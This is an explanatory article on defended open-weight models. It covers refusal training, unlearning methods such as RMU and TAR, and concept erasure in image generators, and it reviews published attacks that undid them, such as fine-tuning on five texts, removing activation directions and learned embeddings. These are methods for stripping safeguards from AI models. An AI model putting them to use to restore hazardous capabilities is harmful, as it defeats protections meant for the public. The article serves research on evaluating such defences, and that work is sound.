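# Releasing defended model weights for outside attack, and the record of breaks

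## What is a defended open-weight model, and what counts as breaking it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. A defended open-weight model has had extra training before release to make it refuse certain requests or lack certain knowledge, and to make this hard to undo by changing the weights. Researchers call such changes tampering, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it can withstand. Groups that build these safeguards have often published the defended weights, first for image generators and then for language models, and other groups have downloaded them and tried to remove the safeguards. Most of the independent evidence on whether the safeguards work comes from those attempts.

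### Why the protection has to sit in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users send and what the model returns, watch accounts for misuse, and close them. It cannot enforce these protections once someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such filters are worth releasing alongside open weights, but note that users can trivially disable them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, make much the same point about monitoring and access controls, which stop applying once the weights are open.

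Developers also have no reliable way to recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

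A defence that acts during or after someone else's fine-tuning (further training on new data) needs somebody in charge of the fine-tuning, such as a company that sells it as a service. With open weights, nobody fills that role, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, concentrates on defences that developers build in before release.

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about it means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker has and does. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence called tampering attack resistance (TAR), assumes an attacker who holds the weights and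 can change them freely within reasonable computing limits, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Such a limit is the defence's stated budget. The paper excludes anyone willing to spend a large part of the model's original training cost, since that person could train an unprotected model instead.

### Refusal and removal of knowledge

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It leaves what the model knows about harmful subjects in the weights, and very little fine-tuning will bring that knowledge out. Tamirisa and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta published in 2024, and fine-tuned it in five set-ups, each making ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant follows harmful instructions. Test prompts designed to get round the refusals succeeded 14.7% of the time before fine-tuning and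 72.5% of the time, on average, afterwards.

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a user who gets past an unlearned model's refusals still gets nothing dangerous, because the model no longer has the knowledge. They were writing mainly about closed models, where the provider applies unlearning before serving the model. Unlearning in an open-weight model has to withstand more, because an attacker can train the model further at leisure, either to reteach the missing knowledge or to recover whatever the unlearning left behind.

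Unlearning needs two bodies of text, a forget set with content the model should lose and a retain set with content it should keep. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of papers and documents on hazardous domains, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both sets can also come from a single subject. For one of their biosecurity datasets, Tamirisa and colleagues had another language model label 49,984 passages of biology text as cellular biology or not; 7,558 went into the forget set and 42,426 into the retain set. The model loses useful knowledge if harmless biology ends up in the forget set, and it relearns what the training is supposed to remove if hazardous material ends up in the retain set.

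### Fine-tuning as an attacker uses it

Most attacks on these safeguards use fine-tuning, the same procedure honest users apply to adapt a model to their own documents. The attacker picks a dataset and feeds it to the model in batches. After each batch, the training program measures how far the model's predictions were from the text and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each update is called a step. The batch size is the number of examples used for each step, and the learning rate controls how far the weights move.

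The learning rate may change over a run according to a schedule. The schedule may start with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero over the first steps, and may end with a decay, in which it falls. A random seed is a number that determines the random elements of a run, mainly the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the same attack with the data shuffled differently, but they can produce different results.

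Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, comes from *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Tamirisa and colleagues used a rank of 16 when they attacked their own defence this way. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The reduction can be larger over a whole model. *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many such adapted models at once, gives an example of a 10,000-fold reduction with comparable accuracy.

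The amount of data an attack uses depends on both its number of steps and its batch size. One attack on Tamirisa and colleagues' list runs for 500 steps at batch size 32 on the biosecurity forget set, which has 7,558 passages. It uses 500 × 32 = 16,000 examples, or slightly more than two passes through the set. Most of the other attacks on the list use batch size 64, at which 500 steps would use 32,000 examples, or more than four passes.

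Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas tests by other groups have confirmed resistance to around several hundred steps at best. Some of this gap, perhaps much of it, may come from the different units, since 300 steps at batch size 64 use 19,200 examples. (Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look far wider.) The number of steps is also a poor guide to an attack's cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether finding suitable data would slow an attacker down.

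### How testers score an attack

The usual test of whether knowledge has been removed is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built at a cost of over $200,000. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668. To avoid the most sensitive material, specialists wrote the questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, reasoning that a model that lacks knowledge of those probably lacks the sensitive knowledge too. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned.

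Guessing yields 25%. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5% on the biosecurity part, about 45 points above guessing. A tampered model that reaches 48% has therefore regained half of what the defence took away. The undefended model scores 47.8% on chemical security and 46.4% on cybersecurity, only 21 to 23 points above guessing, so even a complete failure of the defence would raise the score less in those domains. Low scores also have more than one possible cause. Qi and colleagues point out that a model might lose the ability to produce the right answer letter and still give the answer in running text.

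For refusal, the measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. An "attack" here is one prompt put to the tampered model, so the 72.5% above is a share of prompts, not of fine-tuning runs. Hossain and colleagues use a graded alternative called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

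Neither measure is useful alone. A safeguard that overwrote the weights with noise would resist tampering very well, as Tamirisa and colleagues remark, but the model would be worthless. So testers add a general test, commonly MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which covers 57 tasks across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Its questions have four options, so guessing again gives 25%, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still evaluates with WMDP and MMLU together.

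MMLU scores can understate how much a defense has damaged a model, though. Qi and colleagues measured one of the published TAR models at 55.0% on MMLU, against 65.7% for the undefended original. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the same model scored 4.8%, against 74.4% for the original.

General ability also matters after an attack, and researchers disagree about what counts as a successful one. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the model stays largely capable, because a badly damaged model may comply with harmful requests without giving useful help. In their experiments, they exclude any attack that lowers the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. They regard this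 as a problem for the attacker, but concede that honest users could also end up with a poor model if their training data accidentally included forget-set material.

Papers also differ in how they combine results from many attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report the average over 26 attacks in biosecurity. Hossain and colleagues run a search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and report the worst outcome that stays within their limit on lost ability. A defence that holds against most settings but fails under two or three will still have a good average, even though an attacker needs only one setting that works. The worst case therefore seems the better measure for a claim about security, as Qi and colleagues argue.

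### From claim to outside test

The cycle of release and attack has four steps. Researchers describe a defence and state what it withstands. They publish the checkpoint, a saved set of the defended weights. People who had no part in building the defence attack it and report the results. Then the claim stands, or its authors revise it. A break is a published result in which the safeguard fails, although researchers dispute whether an attack that exceeds the stated budget should count.

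According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After Qi and colleagues tested the published checkpoint, the TAR team released a corrected one, and the revised paper refers to hundreds of steps.

If only a paper and its code were released, outsiders could still train the defence themselves, but they would be attacking their own copy. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, did this with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Their simulated attacks lasted 4 to 16 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, used 64 and report that resistance grows with the number of steps. Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers out of their TAR models without any fine-tuning. This is evidence about the method, in what may well be a weaker form, but it doesn't show how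 the published model would have fared.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used eight data-centre graphics processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, to train TAR. Testers who download the released weights avoid that expense, as well as any dispute over whether they reproduced the defence faithfully. Hossain and colleagues used the original developers' weights for all five specially defended models in their study, even though their toolkit has code to train several defences from scratch, including TAR.

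A released checkpoint also lets outsiders run tests that its makers never ran. Qi and colleagues repeated the TAR paper's attacks with new seeds, put the model through seven general tests, and compared two successive releases. This testing revealed the collapse on GSM8K. They also needed the TAR code to rerun the original attacks exactly before varying them.

One checkpoint cannot represent every model that the same method might produce, so when it fails, its developers may blame the training run. TAR's developers traced a weakness in their first release to forget-set content that had got into the retain set. They cleaned the data and trained again with the same method. Only further attacks on the new checkpoint could then show whether the fault lay in the first run or in the method.

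## How were erased concepts recovered from released image generators?

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, went through this cycle before language models did. Researchers usually worked with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and mostly with version 1.4. They wanted it to stop drawing certain things, such as an artist's style, an actor's face or a copyrighted character. Retraining it from scratch on cleaned data would have been very expensive, so they altered the finished model instead and called this concept erasure.

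### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts, as Kim and Qi (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent code, and can expand a latent code back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its words. During training, a denoising network learns to predict the random noise added to an image's latent code, given the noisy code and the image's caption.

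To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove a little of it at each step, for example over 50 steps. The autoencoder then expands the result into an image. The prompt affects every step because its embeddings enter the network through cross-attention layers.

To strengthen the prompt's effect, the program gets two predictions at each step, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and combines them:

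ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy code and ε is the predicted noise. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and a scale α above 1 amplifies it. This is classifier-free guidance, and several erasure methods are variations on it.

### How a concept is erased

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven methods, all from the first nine months of 2023. One of them, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), puts guidance into reverse. Fine-tuning moves the weights until the model, given the name e of the unwanted concept, predicts

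ε₀(z, ∅) − η [ε₀(z, e) − ε₀(z, ∅)]

where ε₀ is the original model's prediction and η sets the strength. Because of the minus sign, the name now steers the picture away from whatever the original model would have drawn.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no fine-tuning. It replaces matrices in the cross-attention layers with new ones, which a formula gives directly. In simplified form, the new matrix W is the one that minimises

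‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix, c_erase is the embedding of the unwanted concept and c_target is the embedding of a stand-in. After the edit, an actor's name has roughly the effect that "a person" had before. Further terms in the formula limit the change to other concepts.

Negative Prompt leaves the weights unchanged. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, so each denoising step moves away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is a more elaborate version whose correction varies from step to step. Neither protects an open-weight model, since anyone running it can go back to ordinary guidance.

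The remaining methods, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts, all fine-tune the model. For instance, Selective Amnesia can train it to draw clowns or middle-aged people when the prompt names a particular actor. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that erasure methods have commonly mapped the unwanted concept to a fixed substitute, either something generic or an empty prompt. This ties the erasure closely to the words for the concept, and developers mostly tested it with those words and close variants.

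### A new word for an erased concept

Pham and colleagues suspected that the erasure methods were filtering the input. If so, the model could still draw the concept when given some other input. They assumed an attacker who has the weights but may not change them, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures online. They excluded fine-tuning because training the erased model on enough pictures of the concept would trivially restore it. Their attack is therefore weaker than the tampering that language-model defences have to withstand.

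Pham and colleagues adapted Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching an image generator a new word. The attacker adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and adjusts only its embedding, until the erased model does well at removing noise from example pictures of the erased concept. They used 6 pictures for a style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object. They then prompted the model with "a photo of a" followed by the placeholder. The standard technique failed against Negative Prompt and SLD, so they had to include the altered guidance when training the embedding.

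They erased ten easily recognised classes of objects, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and ran an image classifier on 500 pictures per class. They also erased two people, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, and used a celebrity detector on those pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the software detected the erased concept, first with its ordinary name in the prompt and then with the learned embedding.

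| Method | Changes the weights? | Objects: name → embedding | People: name → embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | 0.2 → 60.1 | 0.4 → 60.7 |
| UCE | Yes | 2.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 62.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6 → 40.3 | 4.8 → 67.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9 → 44.6 | 0.3 → 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04 → 45.5 | 1.9 → 76.6 |
| Negative Prompt | No | 28.6 → 76.2 | 44.7 → 73.2 |
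| SLD, medium setting | No | 23.0 → 79.5 | 5.0 → 72.3 |

Averaged over the seven methods, object accuracy rose from 9.89% to 57.94% after the attack, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For people, Pham and colleagues report a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although the post-attack figures in their table average 65.6%. For artistic styles, 50 participants rated on a five-point scale how well generated pictures matched real examples, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

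Only the five methods that change the weights matter for an open-weight release. For those five, the attack raised the averages from 3.5% to 50.0% for objects and from 1.5% to 62.7% for people. Its success rate on objects was somewhat lower than the headline figure, but these methods had erased the concepts much more thoroughly before the attack.

Pham and colleagues call SLD the hardest method to circumvent, especially at its strongest setting, SLD-Max, though that setting could change a picture's content entirely. But in their object results, SLD's medium setting had the highest recovery of any method, and Selective Amnesia had the lowest. Forget-Me-Not kept recovery at or near zero for chain saws, churches and English springer spaniels. The paper's claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is therefore too strong for objects. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a few failures,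 and say the models concerned could also draw badly for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

These exceptions may also partly reflect how the models were trained. For artistic styles, Pham and colleagues attacked checkpoints released by ESD's developers, but they trained the ESD object and person models themselves. They also trained every model for the other four weight-changing methods, using the developers' code where it covered the concept and adapting it where it didn't. Forget-Me-Not came without training details, so they adjusted its settings until the erasure appeared to work. The figures for objects and people are therefore evidence about the methods rather than about any published checkpoint. The ESD style results come closest here to testing a released defended model.

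### Could the embedding carry the concept itself?

Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure had cut the link between a word and an image but left the model able to draw the image. However, an embedding trained on pictures of garbage trucks could amount to a description of a garbage truck, assembled from shapes and colours that the model can still draw. Its success would then be poor evidence that the erased knowledge had survived.

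They ran two checks. In the first, they tried Textual Inversion on four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, the image collection they searched as a guide to Stable Diffusion's training data, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appear rarely or not at all. In the second, they trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits, with and without the digit 0. The technique worked much worse for the characters and the digit that were scarce or missing in training. That counts against the objection, but the evidence consists of sample pictures without scores, and much worse results don't rule out that an embedding supplies part of a concept.

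They also found that embeddings learned on an erased model worked in the original Stable Diffusion, and took this as further support. This support seems weak, since an embedding that merely described the concept would presumably work in both models.

 

A learned embedding can also produce more recognisable images of a concept than the ordinary word does. With ESD, the classifier recognised 87.4% of the recovered churches, compared with 79.6% of those the original model generated from the word "church". Participants likewise rated the recovered styles above the original model's versions. The recovery rates therefore do not measure what fraction of the knowledge was left.

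### Concepts that return without any examples

Better evidence comes from experiments that never show the model the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on other pictures, as an ordinary user might. They call the return of an erased concept under these conditions "concept resurgence". Of the seven erasure methods they tested, only ESD and UCE were also in the 2023 study.

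In one experiment, researchers erased 100 celebrities from image generators, then fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. Models erased with ESD drew recognisable versions of the erased people 14.4% of the time before this fine-tuning and 95.0% of the time afterwards. The figure rose from 0.0% to 69.3% for EraseDiff, which also erases concepts by fine-tuning, and from 4.2% to 39.1% for MACE, which combines a direct edit with fine-tuning. The 250 pictures showed none of the erased people, so the knowledge of what they looked like must still have been in the weights.

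The "unrelated" pictures used for fine-tuning also showed celebrities, so they were somewhat related to the erased concepts. Results also varied with the concept. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on things such as trout, bees and roses, the rate at which the erased objects appeared rose from 19.2% to 99.0% with ESD but stayed below 5% with MACE. The film character Iron Man came back less often, appearing in 10.0% of pictures with ESD and 36.7% with EraseDiff. Some erasures had barely worked even before fine-tuning. Models treated with a method called SDD still drew the erased celebrities 55.6% of the time.

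UCE's celebrity figure rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights and used the lighter LoRA method for the others. They conjecture that UCE resists fine-tuning because it maps the name directly to a broader concept. Yet Pham and colleagues had recovered people from their own UCE models 62.3% of the time with a learned embedding. UCE apparently makes a lasting break in the link from the name but leaves much of the model's ability to draw the person, so resistance to this kind of fine-tuning does not prove that a concept has been removed.

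Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, based on a simplified linear diffusion model. Let C be the set of directions that the erased concept occupies, and let S be the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They derive a lower bound on the part of the push that falls within C:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) · √γ

In this formula, α_t (unrelated to the guidance scale) falls as the picture gets noisier, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The bound doesn't fully support this, because they define γ by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with C. If a single direction in S is at right angles to C, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also applies to how far the weights move within C, which doesn't establish whether the old concept comes back. Their experiments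 are much stronger evidence than the bound.

### Defences trained against the attack

Other researchers responded by including attacks in the erasure training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. It alternates between searching for an altered prompt that makes the current model draw the erased concept and updating the model so that this prompt stops working. A direct version of this badly reduced picture quality, so they added a retain set of ordinary prompts on which the model must keep matching the original.

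Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the text encoder than by training the denoising network. They list as an advantage that the hardened encoder can be plugged into other diffusion models. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight release, because someone with the files could presumably restore the original model by putting the original encoder back.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) uses the attack mainly to find weak points. Its first stage repeatedly erases the concept, learns a new embedding that recovers it, and keeps that embedding. The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from all the collected embeddings while using a related "anchor" concept to help preserve everything else.

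Srivatsan and colleagues report that the 2023 attack still broke AdvUnlearn and two other hardened methods, RACE and RECE. They attribute this to developers having tested mostly against changes to a few words of the prompt, whereas a learned embedding can take values that correspond to no word. They were promoting a competing method, but others have reported similar results. *SuMa* (2025), which also proposes a new method, reports that RACE remains vulnerable and that STEREO is resistant but somewhat reduces picture quality.

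### Outside tests of the later defences

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ran a wider set of tests on ten objects and three artistic styles. The team included two developers of ESD and UCE and three of the researchers who had attacked those methods in 2023. It also tested its own task-vector method, which fine-tunes a model towards a concept and then shifts the weights the opposite way. The study is therefore an outside test of STEREO and RECE, but not of every method it covered.

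Lu and colleagues tried to recover erased concepts with learned embeddings, and also by having the original model begin a picture and the erased model finish it. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, in the bottom row, directly trains the model to be worse at the concept.

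| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention version | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, version for other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
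| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

RECE resisted an attack that changes the words of the prompt, which succeeded only 7.2% of the time, but a learned embedding recovered the concept in 58.2% of pictures. This fits Srivatsan and colleagues' explanation. STEREO resisted both attacks but did worse when given pictures to finish that the original model had started. Like a learned embedding, such a picture may already contain the concept, because the original model has worked on it for ten steps. The low figure for gradient ascent suggests that a partly finished picture isn't enough by itself to recover the concept, though the gradient-ascent models were also poor at drawing other things.

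The results for learned embeddings also help answer the earlier objection. Embeddings failed more than 93% of the time against models defended with STEREO or task vectors, though these models still drew more than half of the unrelated concepts recognisably. If an embedding could carry a whole concept into any working generator, it should have succeeded against them.

Lu and colleagues also tested the models without using example pictures or searching for a better prompt. They added noise after each denoising step, repeated the process at several noise levels and kept the picture closest to the erased concept. This recovered the concept in 21.9% of pictures for UCE and 30.7% for the cross-attention version of ESD. Ordinary samplers that include some randomness reached 17 to 18% for UCE. The average for STEREO was 1.1%, although in individual cases added noise brought back a concept, such as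 a church, that the other attacks had missed.

Lu and colleagues use these results to distinguish avoidance, in which a model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from removal, in which it becomes much less able to draw the concept. UCE and ESD look like avoidance, gradient ascent looks like removal, and STEREO falls between them. The methods that best resisted attempts to recover erased concepts also did the most damage to unrelated ones. Researchers also debate whether unlearning in language models is avoidance or removal.

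Lu and colleagues did not change the erased model's weights in any of their tests, and Suriyakumar and colleagues did not fine-tune models erased with AdvUnlearn or STEREO. STEREO's good results are therefore weak evidence that it would resist someone who downloads the model and trains it further.

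## How was the knowledge that RMU suppressed brought back?

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) was an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from language models, as concept erasure had tried to remove styles and faces from image models. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in the same paper as the WMDP benchmark, and published models treated with it. Other researchers downloaded one of these models and recovered almost all of the biosecurity score that RMU had removed. They did this in one experiment by fine-tuning the model on five short texts, and in another without changing any weights.

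### Steering activations towards noise

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights based on its final output, whereas RMU adjusts them based on the activations at a single layer, which Li and colleagues chose from the earlier part of the stack.

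Before training, the program draws a random vector u of length 1, with as many entries as a token has activations, and keeps it fixed from then on. For text from the forget set, training tries to make this quantity small:

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

M(t) stands for the activations, at the chosen layer, of the model in training, and c sets the size of the target. For text from the retain set the quantity is

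L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

where M₀(t) stands for the original model's activations. The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The forget term pushes the model's internal representation of every token in a hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point. The retain term penalises any departure from the original model on harmless text. For Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200. They updated weights only in that layer and the two before it. The other 29 layers kept their original weights, and those after layer 7 processed its altered output.

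The target can be random because its direction turned out not to matter. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations larger, which seems to make them hard for later layers to process. A random vector of the same size worked equally well.

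RMU's developers collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, so they used Wikitext instead. The retain set therefore contained few examples of the harmless biology the model was supposed to keep.

### What Li and colleagues claimed

The table gives their scores, in percent, before and after RMU.

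| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. The best of them left the biosecurity score at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. Other researchers have since reproduced the drop in biosecurity scores under RMU. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), RMU brought four models down to between 30% and 39%.

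The overall MMLU score changed little, but scores on some subjects close to the target fell much more. Zephyr's score on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing yields, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. College biology fell less, from 68.1% to 63.2%. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law instead, the score on jurisprudence, a subject they wanted the model to retain, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

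Li and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge. First, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the right answer off a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, so they concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Second, they used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request. GCG broke the refusals of the original Yi-34B in under 50 rounds, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried GCG on only one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

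These claims concerned closed models, which an attacker can reach only through a company's service. For open-weight models, Li and colleagues claimed only that unlearning would limit what people could do with a model as released, and they said explicitly that it did not address relearning.

RMU's developers also ran the fine-tuning test. They applied the earlier version of the method to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, then fine-tuned it on the whole cybersecurity forget set, and the cybersecurity score recovered. They remarked that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Their experiment could not settle this, because the forget set contains the hazardous material and the model may have learned it again.

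### Five texts, or none

To tell recovery from relearning, an attacker has to use data that could not teach the missing knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using the Zephyr checkpoint that Li and colleagues had published. In their tests, the original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biosecurity and the unlearned one scored 29.9%.

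Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the drop. This took 15 steps, with one example per step and three passes through the data. Five scientific abstracts can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned on ten texts from the biology retain set, which excludes the hazardous topics, and got 61.6%. They call these texts "unrelated", which is slightly too strong because the texts are still about biology, but they shouldn't contain what WMDP asks about.

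The experiment without any change to the weights is even harder to explain as relearning. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous prompts, and took the average difference at each layer as the direction in which RMU had pushed them. With this component removed from the activations while the model ran, the score was 64.7%, slightly above the original's. It was enough to do this at the three layers that RMU had trained. The knowledge must have been in the published weights all along, because nothing else could have supplied it. (Deeb and Roger, working at about the same time, reached a similar view of RMU by fine-tuning on neighbouring facts.)

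Unlike fine-tuning, this attack requires access to the original model. Anyone can download the original Zephyr, but a developer might release only an unlearned version. Łucki and colleagues therefore also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone. The biosecurity score then reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text they used for comparison, and MMLU fell by three to five points. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had reached 54.2% in July 2024 by removing a single direction across all layers.

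Łucki and colleagues also recovered part of the score by adding an optimised prefix to the prompt, by pruning a small share of the weights, and by altering the spelling of questions. They designed the altered questions against the Zephyr checkpoint, but the same questions also raised the published Mixtral checkpoint's score by up to 29%. The original model scored only 42.6% in cybersecurity, so there was less to recover, but fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples still raised its score from 27.7% to 41.7%.

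### Why the earlier tests had looked so good

Łucki and colleagues talked to the unlearned Zephyr. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then started to misspell words, and finally wrote nonsense. It reacted to words such as "viruses" and "pathogens" whatever the purpose of the question. In one test question, the layer 7 activations of nearly all the tokens looked alike from the first piece of the word "virulence" onward, while the tokens before it were unaffected.

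RMU therefore works more by detecting hazardous text than by erasing knowledge. Something in the early layers responds to a hazardous word and adds heavy noise to the model's processing of the text that follows. That would explain why GCG failed in Li and colleagues' test. GCG tries to make the model begin its reply with a particular phrase, but by then the noise is already there. Łucki and colleagues found that even supplying part of a correct answer did not help the model recover. Their own prefix attack aimed to prevent the noise from starting, and it raised the score to 53.9%.

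The same account explains the probe results. A probe can detect only what the model has computed during that run. If noise at layer 7 stops the later layers from computing the answer, the probe cannot detect it, even though the weights could produce it under other conditions. Li and colleagues' measurement was sound, but their conclusion about what RMU had done to the knowledge does not follow from it.

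For the prefix attack at least, the recovered score of 53.9% may overstate how much help an attacker would get. Łucki and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, took whichever of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, so a model can score well even if its written answers are unreadable. Their best prefixes brought back most of the score without necessarily restoring the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other prefixes made the model fluent and confident but often wrong.

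### Did unlearning do better than safety training?

Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning differs from ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. For comparison, they trained Zephyr with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Given two answers to the same question, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Here the preferred answer was a refusal, and the rejected one was the correct answer to a hazardous question. They also trained a model with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that uses only the rejected answers, and added a term to the training objective to protect harmless knowledge.

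The table shows scores on WMDP biosecurity, in percent, except for the last row. The undefended model scored 64.4% there and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
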